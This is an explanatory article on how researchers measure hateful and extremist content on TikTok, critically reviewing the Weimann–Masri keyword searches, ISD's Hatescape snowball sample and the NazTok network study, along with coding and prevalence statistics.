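# Harmful and extremist content on TikTok: what content analyses have found and how they measure it

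## TikTok, extremist content and how a content analysis works

TikTok is a social media service for making, sharing and watching short videos. The Chinese company ByteDance launched a version for China, Douyin, in 2016, and TikTok became available worldwide in 2018, when ByteDance merged it with another video app, Musical.ly. TikTok now reports more than one billion users. A few of them post material that praises terrorists, denies the Holocaust or attacks people for their religion or ethnicity, and since 2020 researchers and campaign groups have tried to measure how much of it there is.

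Researchers mainly use content analysis, in which they sort a sample of posts into defined categories by written rules and then count the posts in each. The counts are easy to misread because they depend on where the researchers looked and what they decided to call hateful.

### What users see and what researchers can search

TikTok opens on the For You feed, where videos chosen by a recommendation system play one after another. Weimann and Masri (2021), in *TikTok’s Spiral of Antisemitism*, summarise the company's own account of the ranking. The system weighs what a user has liked, shared, followed and commented on, then details of the video such as its caption, sound and hashtags, and then settings such as language and country. Friendships matter less than on older networks. In *Hate in Small Portions* (2026), a study of antisemitic posts for VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism,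 Wyn Brodersen and Maik Fielitz point out that this lets an extremist video that borrows a popular joke or tune reach people whom no extremist account could reach. Every user also gets a different feed, so no researcher can simply look at "what TikTok shows".

Several other features matter in these studies because hateful material spreads through them or researchers can search them. A hashtag is a searchable label that the person posting adds to a video. A sound is an audio track that any user can attach to a new video, so one song or speech can link thousands of otherwise unrelated posts. A duet places a new video beside someone else's, and a stitch opens a new video with a clip of another. People use both to answer, mock or endorse a video, so a coder has to judge two people's words at once. Comments and usernames also contain text, and a harmless video can have hateful comments under it.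 Livestreams are the hardest to study because they usually leave no public post to code unless somebody records them.

Searching also misses some content. Weimann and Masri could not find memes and videos without captions. When they searched for Adolf Hitler's name, TikTok showed no results, only a notice about hateful behaviour, but users could still put the name in hashtags. Blocking a search term makes the material harder for ordinary users to find and for researchers to count.

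### Who runs TikTok and what it forbids

Since 22 January 2026, a separate company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, has run TikTok in the United States. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that ByteDance gave up control there under a 2024 law that would otherwise have banned the app. The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each hold 15%. According to Outlook Business' *TikTok finally separates US operations*, a group of new investors that includes these three holds 50% in total, affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold 30.1% and ByteDance itself holds 19.9%. ByteDance still owns and runs TikTok outside the United States.

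The separation is not complete. The joint venture licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and has committed to retraining it on American users' data. It has the final say over safety policy and moderation in the United States, according to a Silver Lake release. TikTok's global companies keep control of advertising, e-commerce and the links between the US and international products, according to a news story on LexisNexis. The joint venture also publishes its own enforcement figures. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data*, reported that the joint venture had removed more than 14 million fake accounts. Anyone comparing TikTok's figures across 2026 therefore has to check which company issued them and which users they cover.

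TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the joint venture filed with California's attorney general in April, is the fullest source for the rules. It reproduces the Community Guidelines that took effect on 13 September 2025. Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), a page that tracks changes to such documents, recorded TikTok's notice of an update on 24 September 2026, so the wording of particular rules may have changed since.

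Under the 2025 text TikTok protects people on thirteen grounds, among them race, religion, sex, disability, caste and immigration status. It forbids users to:

- encourage violence, segregation or discrimination against people on those grounds
- claim supremacy over a protected group, or spread hateful conspiracy theories about one
- deny or minimise well-documented atrocities such as the Holocaust
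- compare people to animals or objects, or use hateful slurs
- display the symbols of hateful movements

TikTok has a milder rule for stereotypes and insinuations that "may demean or undermine the inclusion of protected groups". They can stay on the platform, but the company keeps them out of the For You feed and away from users under 18. It allows satire, criticism, educational material, debate about public policy, and slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed.

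A second set of rules concerns organisations. TikTok bars violent extremist entities, which it defines as non-state groups or individuals who engage in or advocate violence against civilians for political, religious, ethnic or ideological ends. It also bars hateful organisations, violent criminal groups and people who have committed mass or serial violence. Users may not praise any of them or give them money or other help, and TikTok's *Combatting extremism and radicalisation* (2025) restates this ban. Users who quote a hateful organisation, even in a way that looks neutral, must make clear that they do not mean to promote it. TikTok is more lenient about groups that fight mainly against states. Users may discuss these groups as long as the discussion does not promote violence.

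In studies of what TikTok takes down, researchers may record a failure of moderation when milder content stays online, even though TikTok's rules allow it. For example, they may code an insinuating joke as hate and find it still online a month later.

### Hate, extremism and the far right

Researchers mostly use their own definitions. *Hatescape* (O'Connor, 2021), a report on TikTok from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank based in London, sets out definitions that are a useful reference point. ISD defines hate as beliefs or practices that attack, malign, delegitimise or exclude a whole class of people because of characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. This includes people who do so indirectly, for instance through conspiracy theories. ISD defines extremism as advocating a belief system in which one identity-based group is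 superior to all others and ought to dominate them.

ISD uses the political scientist Cas Mudde's definition of the far right, which covers groups and people who support at least three of five things: nationalism, racism, xenophobia, a strong state and opposition to democracy. Mudde divides the far right into the radical right, which accepts democracy in principle, and the extreme right, which rejects it. Both regard inequality between people as natural and good.

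These categories only partly overlap. A user who shouts a slur at a stranger commits an act of hate but may have no ideology. A propaganda clip from the jihadist group ISIS is extremist but not far-right. A radical-right politician's campaign video may contain nothing that TikTok forbids. So a study of "hate" and a study of "far-right content" can sample the same week of TikTok and correctly report quite different totals.

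Coders also have trouble judging intent, since a photograph of a dictator might illustrate a history lesson or a tribute. ISD's coders excluded posts that were clearly educational or critical, but they counted uncritical mentions of an extremist as support, alongside outright praise. This choice is defensible and close to TikTok's own rule on neutral-looking quotations, and it gives a higher count than requiring praise would.

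### Two definitions of antisemitism

The choice of definition is especially contested for antisemitism. The best-known is the working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. Its core describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". This is too vague to code with, so in practice coders rely on the eleven examples that accompany it. Several concern Israel, including calling the existence of a State of Israel a racist endeavour, holding Israel to standards not applied to any other democracy, and comparing Israeli policy to that of the Nazis. IHRA adds that such statements could be antisemitic depending on context, and that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country is not antisemitic.

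The Nexus Document, a later text by a group of scholars and advocates in the United States, bases its definition of antisemitism on hostility to Jews because they are Jews. Like the IHRA definition, it treats some speech about Israel as antisemitic, for example when the speaker blames all Jews for what Israel does or repeats old myths about Jewish power. But it does not treat harsh criticism of Israel, opposition to Zionism or disproportionate attention to Israel as antisemitic without some further sign of hostility to Jews.

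Weimann and Masri chose the IHRA definition because it covers the targeting of Israel, arguing that people increasingly disguise antisemitism as a political stance. Critics of the IHRA examples fear the opposite mistake, in which coders record a political opinion as hatred. Coding more videos will not settle this disagreement, which is about how much we can infer about a speaker's attitude to a people from a hostile statement about a state.

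The choice of definition can change how many posts a team reports as antisemitic. Suppose a sample holds 1,000 posts about Jews and Israel. In 40, the user attacks Jews as Jews, and in another 60, the user compares the Israeli government to the Nazis without mentioning Jews. A team that applies the IHRA examples strictly could report 100 antisemitic posts, or 10%. A team using Nexus would report 40, or 4%, plus any of the 60 that showed some other sign of hostility to Jews. With a sample of Holocaust-denial videos, the two teams would report nearly the same figure. The choice therefore matters most when researchers collect posts through terms about Israel. The VOX-Pol study, whose hashtags included one for Zionism, took its wording for explicit antisemitism from Nexus.

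### From question to count

The research question determines what kind of sample a content analysis needs. Weimann and Masri asked, among other things, which formats people use to spread antisemitism on TikTok, and a varied collection of examples can answer that. Estimating how common antisemitism is on TikTok requires a sample drawn from a known population, which is much harder to get.

The next step is to draw a sample. For the VOX-Pol study, Brodersen and Fielitz used 34 hashtags to collect 20,965 posts from January 2025 to February 2026. They kept only posts in German or English with more than 500 views, from accounts registered in certain regions, and then drew a weighted random sample of 2,446 to code by hand. Each step excluded some posts, and the first missed every post that used none of the 34 hashtags. Brodersen and Fielitz call hashtags "a keyhole, not a window". Other teams start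 from known accounts and follow their links to further ones, a method called snowball sampling, which ISD used for its 2021 report. Some draw posts at random, sometimes through the Research API, TikTok's official data interface for approved researchers.

The researchers then write a codebook, the rules by which coders assign posts to categories. It has to specify what the coders are judging (a video, a comment, a whole account) and what to record about it. ISD's codebook had up to 20 items for each video and account. A codebook also has to cover coded references, which are numbers, emojis, images or phrases with a hateful meaning that some people recognize and the person posting can deny. Brodersen and Fielitz put such posts in a separate category, "ambiguously antisemitic". If they had classified every post as either antisemitic or not, the result would have depended heavily on how coders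 classified the doubtful ones.

Coders now watch the videos, read the text and assign the labels. To check that the codebook works, at least two people label the same posts without consulting each other, and the team measures how often they agree. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two people who labelled posts at random would also agree some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960:

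κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement, pₒ, is the share of posts that both coders gave the same label. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two coders label 100 posts as follows.

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A: not hateful | 10 | 70 | 80 |
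| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 15 + 70 = 85 posts, so pₒ is 0.85. Coder A calls 20% of posts hateful and coder B 25%, so by chance both would say "hateful" 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the time and both would say "not hateful" 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the time. That makes pₑ 0.65, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A common rule of thumb treats values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

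Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when the category is rare, as hate usually is. If two coders each mark 6 posts in 100 as hateful, and only 2 of those posts are the same, they still agree on 92 of the 100, but kappa is just 0.29. Even a high kappa shows only that the coders read the posts alike, because two people who both miss the meaning of a number or an emoji will agree and both be wrong.

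Two further measures describe how well a search or program finds hateful posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of all hateful posts that the method flags. If a collection of 10,000 posts contains 100 hateful ones, and a program flags 150 posts of which 75 are hateful, its precision is 50% and its recall is 75%. Precision is easier to measure because researchers only have to read the 150 flagged posts. To estimate recall, they also have to label a random sample of the unflagged posts, since the 25 hateful posts the program missed are among them. Researchers who search TikTok by keyword can report what share of their results was hateful, but they can rarely say how much hateful material the search missed.

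### Four numbers that look alike

Headlines about content analyses tend to conflate four different quantities. For example, an imaginary platform has one million posts and one billion views in a month, including 1,000 hateful posts that together get 500,000 views. Researchers search a few suspicious hashtags and collect 2,000 posts, including 300 of the 1,000 hateful ones.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
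|---|---|---|
| Posts found | count | 300 |
| Share of the topical sample | 300 of 2,000 | 15% |
| Share of all posts | 1,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Share of all views | 500,000 of 1,000,000,000 | 0.05% |

Finding harmful posts shows that the material exists and that moderators had not removed it by then. The number found grows with the researchers' effort, so a rise from one year to the next may only mean that they searched for longer. The share of harmful posts in a topical sample (posts gathered through chosen hashtags or search terms) applies only to the conversation around those terms, and researchers could push it up or down by choosing narrower or broader ones. Brodersen and Fielitz found that about 3% of their coded posts were unambiguously antisemitic, but they say that their figures do not estimate how common antisemitism is on TikTok overall.

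The last two rows measure prevalence, the share of a stated whole that falls in a category. One can change without the other because views on TikTok are unevenly distributed. In the VOX-Pol sample, the typical explicitly antisemitic post had about 1,800 views, while a handful of posts in the study had millions. If one hateful video on the imaginary platform gained five million more views, the share of views would rise from 0.05% to about 0.55%, while the share of posts would stay at 0.1%. The share of views comes closest to measuring what people see, but it is an average across all users. On a service that builds a separate feed for each user, 0.05% of views could mean that nearly everyone occasionally sees a hateful video, or that a small group watches them every day.

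## The first counts: keyword searches in 2020 and 2021

Gabriel Weimann, a communication professor at the University of Haifa, and his research assistant Natalie Masri made what they describe as the first attempt to study the far right on TikTok. They searched the app by hand from February to May 2020 and again in the same months of 2021, and reported how many items they found each time. Their comparison of the two years produced the widely repeated figure of a 912% rise in antisemitism on TikTok, but their method could not really support it.

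### The 2020 search for the far right

Masri came across far-right videos on TikTok by chance while doing research online, and Weimann decided to spend several months surveying the app. He told The Jerusalem Post (*TikTok rife with racist, antisemitic content aimed at children*) that he had thought it was only for kids. The results appeared in Weimann and Masri's *Research Note* (2023), which *Studies in Conflict and Terrorism* first put online in June 2020.

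They started with far-right groups they already knew of, looked for hashtags connected with those groups, moved from the hashtags to accounts, and then looked through the accounts' followers. The last steps are a form of snowball sampling. A search like this is good at finding people who follow one another, but it is likely to miss someone with no such links who posts a single hateful joke.

They found 196 posts. Their table of themes lists 43 under antisemitism and 35 under far-right attackers. They say most of the posts were about antisemitism, and the newspaper repeated this, but 43 of 196 is 22%. The description could be right if many of the posts listed under other themes were also antisemitic, but then 43 would be too low a baseline for any later comparison.

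Weimann told The Jerusalem Post that there were "thousands of videos to go through", but the study gives no total, so the share that the 196 represent is unknown. He said the videos had to be checked by eye because a far-right symbol might appear only on somebody's T-shirt, where a text search would not find it. Some users had named their accounts after mass murderers or the Ku Klux Klan, or had put neo-Nazi number codes in their usernames. The audiences he cited were modest by TikTok's standards. One hashtag for the "white genocide" conspiracy theory had 61,500 views, which would include views of any videos criticising the theory.

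TikTok's own figures suggest how little of the platform's hate speech two researchers can find. Beckerman and Han, two TikTok executives, reported that the company removed 321,786 videos in the United States for hate speech in the first half of 2020, about 1,600 for every post that Weimann and Masri found. The comparison is loose because TikTok counted all kinds of hate, but only in one country and only in videos it removed.

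### The 2021 search for antisemitism

For the second study, *TikTok's Spiral of Antisemitism*, the researchers searched for 20 to 60 minutes a day and saved screenshots and links of whatever matched the IHRA definition. They used ten English search terms. Six were general words such as "Jewish" and "Holocaust". The other four came from conspiracy theories, for example the name of the Rothschild banking family, and were chosen because such theories are popular with young people. This is a sensible way to find conspiracy theories, but it means the themes they found partly reflect the search terms.

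| Antisemitic items found | February–May 2020 | February–May 2021 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 43 | 61 | 42% |
| Comments | 41 | 415 | 912% |
| Usernames | 4 | 59 | 1,375% |

Of the 415 comments, 125 called for or justified violence against Jews, and 54 blamed Jews in general for what Israel does. Many of the rest repeated myths about Jewish power or denied the Holocaust. The 54 comments blaming Jews for Israel's actions would also count as antisemitic under the Nexus definition. That definition might exclude some of the comments that rejected the idea of a Jewish state, but Weimann and Masri do not give a number for those.

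Some of the findings don't depend on comparing years. TikTok had pledged in 2020 to remove antisemitic posts, but in 2021 a user could still find calls for another Holocaust by typing ordinary English words into the search box. A few dozen examples are enough to show this. They also show that there were at least 61 antisemitic posts on TikTok that spring, and there were surely many more.

The study was also right to include comments. For Holocaust Memorial Day in January 2021, TikTok promoted educational videos, including one by Lily Ebert, a survivor of Auschwitz. Users replied with denial and jokes about the camps. Coding only the videos would have missed these replies. Weimann and Masri also noticed commenters replacing "Jews" with a harmless word that sounds similar, to avoid moderation. They point out that their search terms would never have found this, and that they saw it only by reading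 the comments under posts they had already found.

A small number of items can also reach a large audience. Brandeis University's *How social media fuels antisemitism* (2022), which summarises a book containing a chapter by Weimann and Masri, reports that users around the world had accessed one song about the killing of Jews at Auschwitz more than six million times. It describes the total amount of antisemitic content Weimann and Masri found as "minuscule" compared with everything on TikTok.

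### From 415 comments to a headline

On 12 July 2021, seven weeks before Weimann and Masri submitted their article to a journal, the Israeli news agency TPS reported their findings in *New Study Reveals 912% Increase in Anti-Semitic Content on TikTok* (2021). The Jerusalem Post also reported a 912% increase in "antisemitic content", but it included the raw numbers. The 912% refers only to comments. Antisemitic posts, which most readers would take "content" on a video app to mean, rose by 42%. Even adding posts, comments and usernames together, which makes little sense, gives a rise of 508%, from 88 to 535.

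Percentages calculated from such small numbers also change a lot when a count changes by one. If Weimann and Masri had found five antisemitic usernames in 2020 instead of four, the increase would have been 1,080% instead of 1,375%. The 2021 count is uncertain too. They report 59 usernames but sort them into groups of 21, 18, 18 and 6, which add up to 63. The difference of four is as large as the whole 2020 count, though some names may have belonged in two groups.

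Chance alone could explain the change in the number of posts. If antisemitic posts turned up independently and at the same underlying rate in both years, each of the 104 posts would be equally likely to fall in either year, and a split at least as uneven as 43 to 61 would occur about one time in ten. Chance cannot explain the rise from 41 comments to 415, for which the search method matters much more.

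### Whether the two searches were comparable

Weimann and Masri write that because they developed and applied their method in 2020, repeating it lets them monitor changes. But their baseline of 43 posts matches the antisemitism row in the 2020 table, which came from a search for the far right. In 2021 they searched for antisemitism itself, and they wanted a definition that would also cover the extreme left and Islamist extremists. A search for antisemitism would generally find more of it than a search for the far right. The comparison of usernames has the same problem, because in 2021 they ran their ten keywords through TikTok's usernames, whereas in 2020 they followed links outward from far-right groups.

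The comments are the clearest case. In 2021 Weimann and Masri scanned 56,916 comments, and the 415 they judged antisemitic are 0.73% of these. They give no equivalent total for 2020, and without one the tenfold rise could mean almost anything:

| If they scanned this many comments in 2020 | the 41 were this share | and by 2021 the share had |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.05% | fallen by almost two thirds |
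| 5,600 | 0.73% | stayed the same |
| 56,916 | 0.07% | risen tenfold |

The 0.73% figure is also hard to interpret. Weimann and Masri describe the 56,916 comments as replies to antisemitic posts, so 0.73% cannot be the share of all TikTok comments that are antisemitic. But some of the comments they quote as examples of Holocaust denial also appear in their account of replies to the survivors' videos, which were not antisemitic posts. It is unclear whether the 56,916 includes all the replies to those videos.

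Search effort could also have varied a good deal. Daily searches lasted between 20 and 60 minutes, and nothing shows that the average was the same in both years. Over the 120 days of the second study, that comes to between 40 and 120 hours. If the researchers had spent all of that time reading comments, they would have had between 2.5 and 8 seconds for each. They may well have read comments outside those hours, but so little time per comment suggests skimming, which finds blatant comments more reliably than ambiguous ones.

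The paper also gives no measure of agreement between coders, who can differ considerably. In a study of Twitter, *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content. Towards an Applicable Definition of Antisemitism*, Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling (2019) had two trained coders apply the IHRA definition to the same 172 tweets, drawn at random from those containing a word that began with "Jew". The coders spent about two minutes on each tweet. One judged 31 to be antisemitic or probably so, and the other 21. The first coder's count is 48% higher, a bigger gap than the one between Weimann and Masri's counts of posts for 2020 and 2021. Jikeli and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to missed context, lapses in concentration and different readings of a tweet, and only rarely to different readings of the definition. The two coders also marked 25 and 36 of the tweets as calling out antisemitism, so a simple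 tally of tweets that mention Jews would have included objections to antisemitism along with antisemitic tweets.

### What else changed between 2020 and 2021

TikTok was also growing fast. It had 508 million monthly users in December 2019, 689 million in July 2020 and one billion in the summer of 2021, according to company figures reported by NDTV in 2021. If growth was linear between those dates, TikTok had roughly 600 million users in the spring of 2020 and 880 million a year later, an increase of nearly half. The number of antisemitic posts found rose by 42%, so the number per user hardly changed.

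This does not prove that growth explains the rise, because a search of fixed length does not automatically return more hateful posts on a bigger platform. The researchers see only what TikTok ranks near the top of the results in the time they have. If hateful posts kept the same share of those results, the researchers might find about the same number on a platform of any size.

Moderation was changing too. Han explained in *Countering hate on TikTok* (2020) that TikTok was removing content related to some hateful searches as well as blocking the searches. In the *Information provided by the IT companies* (2021), TikTok told the European Commission that it had strengthened its enforcement against hate speech in 2020. It also said that hateful behaviour accounted for 2% of the roughly 62 million videos it removed in the first quarter of 2021, or about 1.2 million. In March 2021, midway through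 the second search, it let users filter the comments on their videos and began prompting people to reconsider unkind ones.

All these measures should have reduced what Weimann and Masri could find. They counted what was still online and searchable after TikTok had intervened, and such a count can rise because people post more hate or because moderators miss more of it. The true rise in hateful posting may therefore have been larger than their counts suggest, or there may have been no rise. Moderation may explain why comments rose so much faster than posts, as The Jerusalem Post suggested, but Weimann and Masri would have found the same pattern if they had read many more comments in 2021 than in 2020.

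Israel and Hamas fought in May 2021, the last month of the second search. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that monitors antisemitism, reported in *Following Start of Mideast Violence, Antisemitic Incidents More Than Double* (2021) that antisemitic incidents in the United States more than doubled during the conflict and its immediate aftermath, compared with the same weeks of 2020. In Britain, the Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity, recorded 661 incidents in May 2021, more than in any previous month, according to its *Antisemitic Incidents Report 2021*.

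Weimann and Masri give only a single total for the four months, so readers cannot compare the weeks before and after the fighting began. The 54 comments blaming Jews for Israel's actions cannot account for much of the rise, because without them there would still be 361, nearly nine times the number for 2020. But wars also bring out other kinds of abuse. When Ebert wished her followers a restful Sabbath that month, users sent her messages praising Hitler. A rise during a war may be real but a poor guide to the long-term trend.

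Antisemitism on TikTok may well have grown in 2021, because there is better evidence that it grew on Twitter. Researchers applied the IHRA definition to representative samples of tweets and found that both the number of antisemitic messages and their share of conversations about Jews rose that year. In The Algemeiner's *Proof That Antisemitism Is Up on Twitter and Other Social Media Platforms* (2023), they put the share at roughly 6% to 20% depending on the period, with the peak in May 2021. A growing platform or a longer search would not by itself have raised this share. Weimann and Masri's counts are compatible with either a similar rise on TikTok or no rise.

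### The spiral

The title of the 2021 paper comes from a different claim, about TikTok's recommendations. In the abstract, Weimann and Masri write that the algorithm "leads to a spiral of hate" by pushing people who come across disturbing content to view more of it. In the body, they say only that it "can" do this. Their argument starts from TikTok's own description of the For You feed. If the system recommends videos like the ones a user has engaged with, someone who watches a hateful video should get more of them.

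The hypothesis is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it. They searched for keywords, which shows what people can find if they look for it. They did not report what TikTok recommended to them afterwards, or compare the feed of an account that watched hateful videos with the feed of one that did not. A user disgusted by such a video may swipe it away at once, and the researchers would have had to measure how the system responds to that.

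The closest their data comes to evidence about TikTok's recommendations is a comment from a user who asked why they were "on antisemitic TikTok". It suggests that some people met this material in their feeds without searching for it, but not whether the feed then gave them more. Other researchers have since tested this directly by using test accounts to watch chosen videos and recording what TikTok recommends next.

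## Samples built by following linked accounts

Weimann and Masri used a form of snowball sampling in their 2020 search. A year later Ciarán O'Connor, an analyst at ISD, used the same technique on a larger scale to collect 1,030 videos for *Hatescape*. ISD has since used versions of it to investigate neo-Nazi networks and hostility to migrants. The technique is a good way to learn how extremists on TikTok find one another and get around bans. The results are not evidence of how common extremism is on TikTok, although journalists have treated them as such.

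### From 157 keywords to 1,030 videos

O'Connor's team worked by hand, because TikTok's data interface in 2021 gave researchers little beyond their own content. Interviewed by Becker (2021), in *On TikTok, misogyny and white supremacy slip through 'enforcement gap'*, O'Connor said he had chosen a snowball method because large-scale searches of TikTok were so difficult. The sample grew in four steps:

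1. ISD drew up 157 keywords associated with extremist people, groups, ideologies and events.
2. Its analysts searched the TikTok app for videos, accounts, hashtags and sounds featuring those keywords, and sometimes searched TikTok's pages through Google as well.
3. They examined the accounts that turned up and identified 177 for the sample.
4. They looked at whom such accounts followed and who followed them, and added those that also posted hateful or extremist material.

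Between 4 and 30 June 2021, the analysts collected 1,030 videos, about eight hours of footage, from 491 accounts. If all 177 original accounts stayed in the sample, the analysts found the other 314, nearly two thirds of the total, by following links.

In the first half of July, ISD applied its codebook of up to 20 items. Coders could copy down some items, such as views, length and upload date, but had to use judgement for others. They could give a video up to three of twelve categories of hate and extremism, and they recorded which of six areas of TikTok's rules it seemed to break. The totals for those six areas sum to 1,024, which suggests that ISD thought nearly every video broke a rule. Coders also recorded whether the post supported an extremist or terrorist. O'Connor gives no measure of inter-coder agreement.

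### What the sample contained

| Category | Videos | Share of the 1,030 |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes white supremacy | 312 | 30% |
| Glorifies an extremist person, group or ideology | 273 | 27% |
| Antisemitic | 153 | 15% |
| Extremist symbols placed in other media | 150 | 15% |
| Anti-Black | 139 | 13% |
| Anti-LGBTQ+ | 90 | 9% |
| Anti-Muslim | 81 | 8% |
| Uses COVID-19 conspiracy theories to attack people | 74 | 7% |
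| Misogynist | 58 | 6% |
| Anti-Asian | 41 | 4% |
| Terrorism footage | 26 | 3% |
| Anti-migrant or anti-refugee | 25 | 2% |

The rows add up to 1,422 because many videos fell into more than one category. The coders separately counted 246 videos (24%) that supported an extremist or terrorist person or organisation. Users denied the Holocaust in 26 videos.

Thirty videos supported the man who killed 51 Muslim worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and livestreamed the attack. Thirteen contained material he had produced, and three more recreated the attack in a video game. O'Connor writes that ten of "these 19 videos" were still online in mid-July, although the two groups total 16. Large platforms had been trying to remove the footage for two years, but it was still available to anyone who searched for it.

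The videos averaged 13,300 views, but half had about 500 or fewer, and 168 had fewer than 100. The most popular, an anti-Asian video about COVID-19, had two million. O'Connor lists the 15 videos with more than 100,000 views, which account for about 58% of all views in the sample. He writes that three of the ten most popular videos, with 3.5 million views between them, contained footage by one jailed American white supremacist, but his list has only two such videos in the top ten, with about 1.6 million views.

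Many of the videos used TikTok's editing tools. In 279 (27%), users added a sound already available on the app, often an ordinary pop song played over pictures of fascist leaders. In 172 (17%), they used duets, stitches, slideshows or visual effects.

### Thirty per cent of what?

*Hatescape* came out on 24 August 2021, and news reports led with the white supremacist videos. USA Today reported that nearly a third of the videos analysed promoted white supremacy, while Business Insider put the share at "over a third". On the same day, in *TikTok 'Hatescape' Hype Ignores Important Details*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, Brown (2021) objected that such reports gave the impression that researchers had simply opened TikTok and been overwhelmed by racism. Brown quoted Mark Pitcavage, an extremism researcher at the ADL, who pointed out that ISD had designed its sample to find extremist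 material.

Brown is right. ISD included only videos that met its definitions of hate or extremism, so all 1,030 were supposed to be hateful or extremist. The 30% is the share of those videos that promoted white supremacy, as opposed to, say, misogyny. It doesn't measure how many of TikTok's other videos were hateful. If ISD had used more keywords about women and fewer about fascists, the 30% would probably have been lower.

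Users must have posted more than six billion videos to TikTok in the first quarter of 2021, because the company said that the roughly 62 million it removed were less than 1% of uploads. ISD collected videos for four weeks, and there is no reason to think it had found all the white supremacist ones. Dividing 312 by six billion therefore would not show that white supremacy on TikTok was negligible either.

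O'Connor disclosed much of this. He explained that ISD had chosen the keywords for their links to extremism and had searched by hand. He warned that a few popular videos raised the average view count, and called the low engagement with most of the videos a positive sign. But he also described the coding as "testing the prevalence of hate", which made the misreading more likely.

Before publication, ISD sent TikTok examples that were still online. TikTok replied that it "categorically prohibits violent extremism and hateful behavior", had removed all the violating content in the report and had used the research to find and remove further accounts. It did not dispute the findings in its reply. ISD wanted the content removed, but other researchers can no longer watch those videos on TikTok to check the coding.

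### Whom a snowball sample finds

A snowball sample over-represents hateful accounts that are linked to one another, so it is skewed even as a sample of hateful accounts. Suppose 100 accounts on a platform post hateful videos. Sixty form a cluster whose members follow one another, and the other 40 have no links to any hateful account. A keyword search finds a tenth of each group, which is six linked accounts and four isolated ones. When the researchers follow the links, the six lead them to the other 54 in the cluster, and the four lead to no other hateful accounts. The final sample has 64 accounts, and 94% of them belong to the cluster, although the cluster contains only 60% of the hateful accounts.

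If the accounts in a linked cluster mostly praise dictators and those outside it mostly tell racist jokes, researchers who sample the cluster will conclude that hate on TikTok is mostly about dictators. Accounts with many followers are also easier to reach, because each follower is another route to them. Statisticians can correct for uneven chances of selection when they know those chances, but they are unknown in a search like ISD's, so nobody can calculate a margin of error.

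This method probably skewed some of the counts in *Hatescape*. O'Connor counted 45 videos that supported Oswald Mosley, the leader of Britain's fascists in the 1930s, and only 13 that supported Hitler. Mosley probably doesn't have three times as many admirers on TikTok. TikTok had disabled the hashtag for Hitler's name, and an analyst who found one group of Mosley supporters would quickly have found more. Single accounts also affected the counts. One supplied 23 videos, and another posted seven of the eight that ISIS had originally released.

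The upload dates are also a poor guide to change over time. The sample has 40 videos from January 2021, 191 from April and 299 from May, probably because TikTok or the users had already taken down many of the older videos, as O'Connor suggests, and because the analysts tended to come across recent ones first, rather than because uploads rose sevenfold in four months. Earlier removals also affect his finding that 81.5% of the videos were still online in mid-July, since anything TikTok had removed before ISD began looking could not enter the sample.

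Following accounts reveals things that a sample of unconnected videos would not. A third of the 491 accounts referred to hate or extremism in their profiles, for example in the username or picture, so someone coding only videos would miss these references. O'Connor found 21 accounts whose usernames suggested the owner had returned after a ban, including one that appeared to be on its seventeenth version. He also found that most of the praise for terrorist groups came from sympathisers, and that only one organisation, an ultranationalist group in Hungary, was openly using TikTok to recruit.

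### NazTok: from one account to two hundred

*NazTok* (Doctor, Fiennes and O'Connor, 2024) studied a network of pro-Nazi accounts. The researchers started with one openly Nazi account, which ISD (2024) says it found about a year before publication. They looked at the accounts it followed and at some that those accounts followed. They added others through keyword searches, shared sounds and TikTok's recommendations, and stopped at 200. An account qualified if it had posted several videos promoting Nazism or displayed Nazi symbols in its profile. The researchers also followed dozens of the accounts to see their private videos, and traced links from TikTok to more than 100 pro-Nazi channels on the messaging app Telegram.

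The Telegram channels provided the best evidence of coordination. In one, with more than 12,000 subscribers, the organisers urged members to flood TikTok with reactions to a neo-Nazi documentary. Elsewhere, a prominent neo-Nazi asked followers to engage with his TikTok videos to boost them. Users who expected a ban advertised a backup account in advance, and one backup had nearly 100,000 views within three days of starting to post Nazi propaganda. Doctor and colleagues conclude that TikTok was reviewing accounts one at a time when it should have been looking at the whole network. They could only infer TikTok's review process from outside, but their conclusion would explain why banned users came back so easily. A random sample of TikTok videos might have included one or two of these accounts, but it would not have shown that their owners were working together.

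The researchers also tested TikTok's recommendations with two accounts. On a new account, they watched ten videos from the network and opened ten of its account pages, without liking or commenting. One of the first three videos on the For You feed showed a Nazi soldier superimposed on a chart of American murder rates by race, and one of the first 25 contained a speech by Hitler, translated into English with AI. Most of the early recommendations were ordinary viral videos. On the other account, which they had used for most of the investigation, seven of ten recent recommendations came from self-identified Nazis or contained Nazi propaganda.

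This supports part of what Weimann and Masri suspected in 2021. A user can receive Nazi videos after watching similar ones, even without pressing "like". But the older account followed several pro-Nazi users, so its feed is unsurprising. The researchers do not describe a comparison account used to watch ten videos about something else. With only one new account, the first Nazi video could also have appeared third or thirtieth by chance.

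In a separate test they reported 50 of the accounts to TikTok for hate speech. Together these had more than 6.2 million views.

| Time after the reports | Accounts banned |
|---|---|
| One day | 0 of 50 |
| Two weeks | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| One month | 23 of 50 (46%) |

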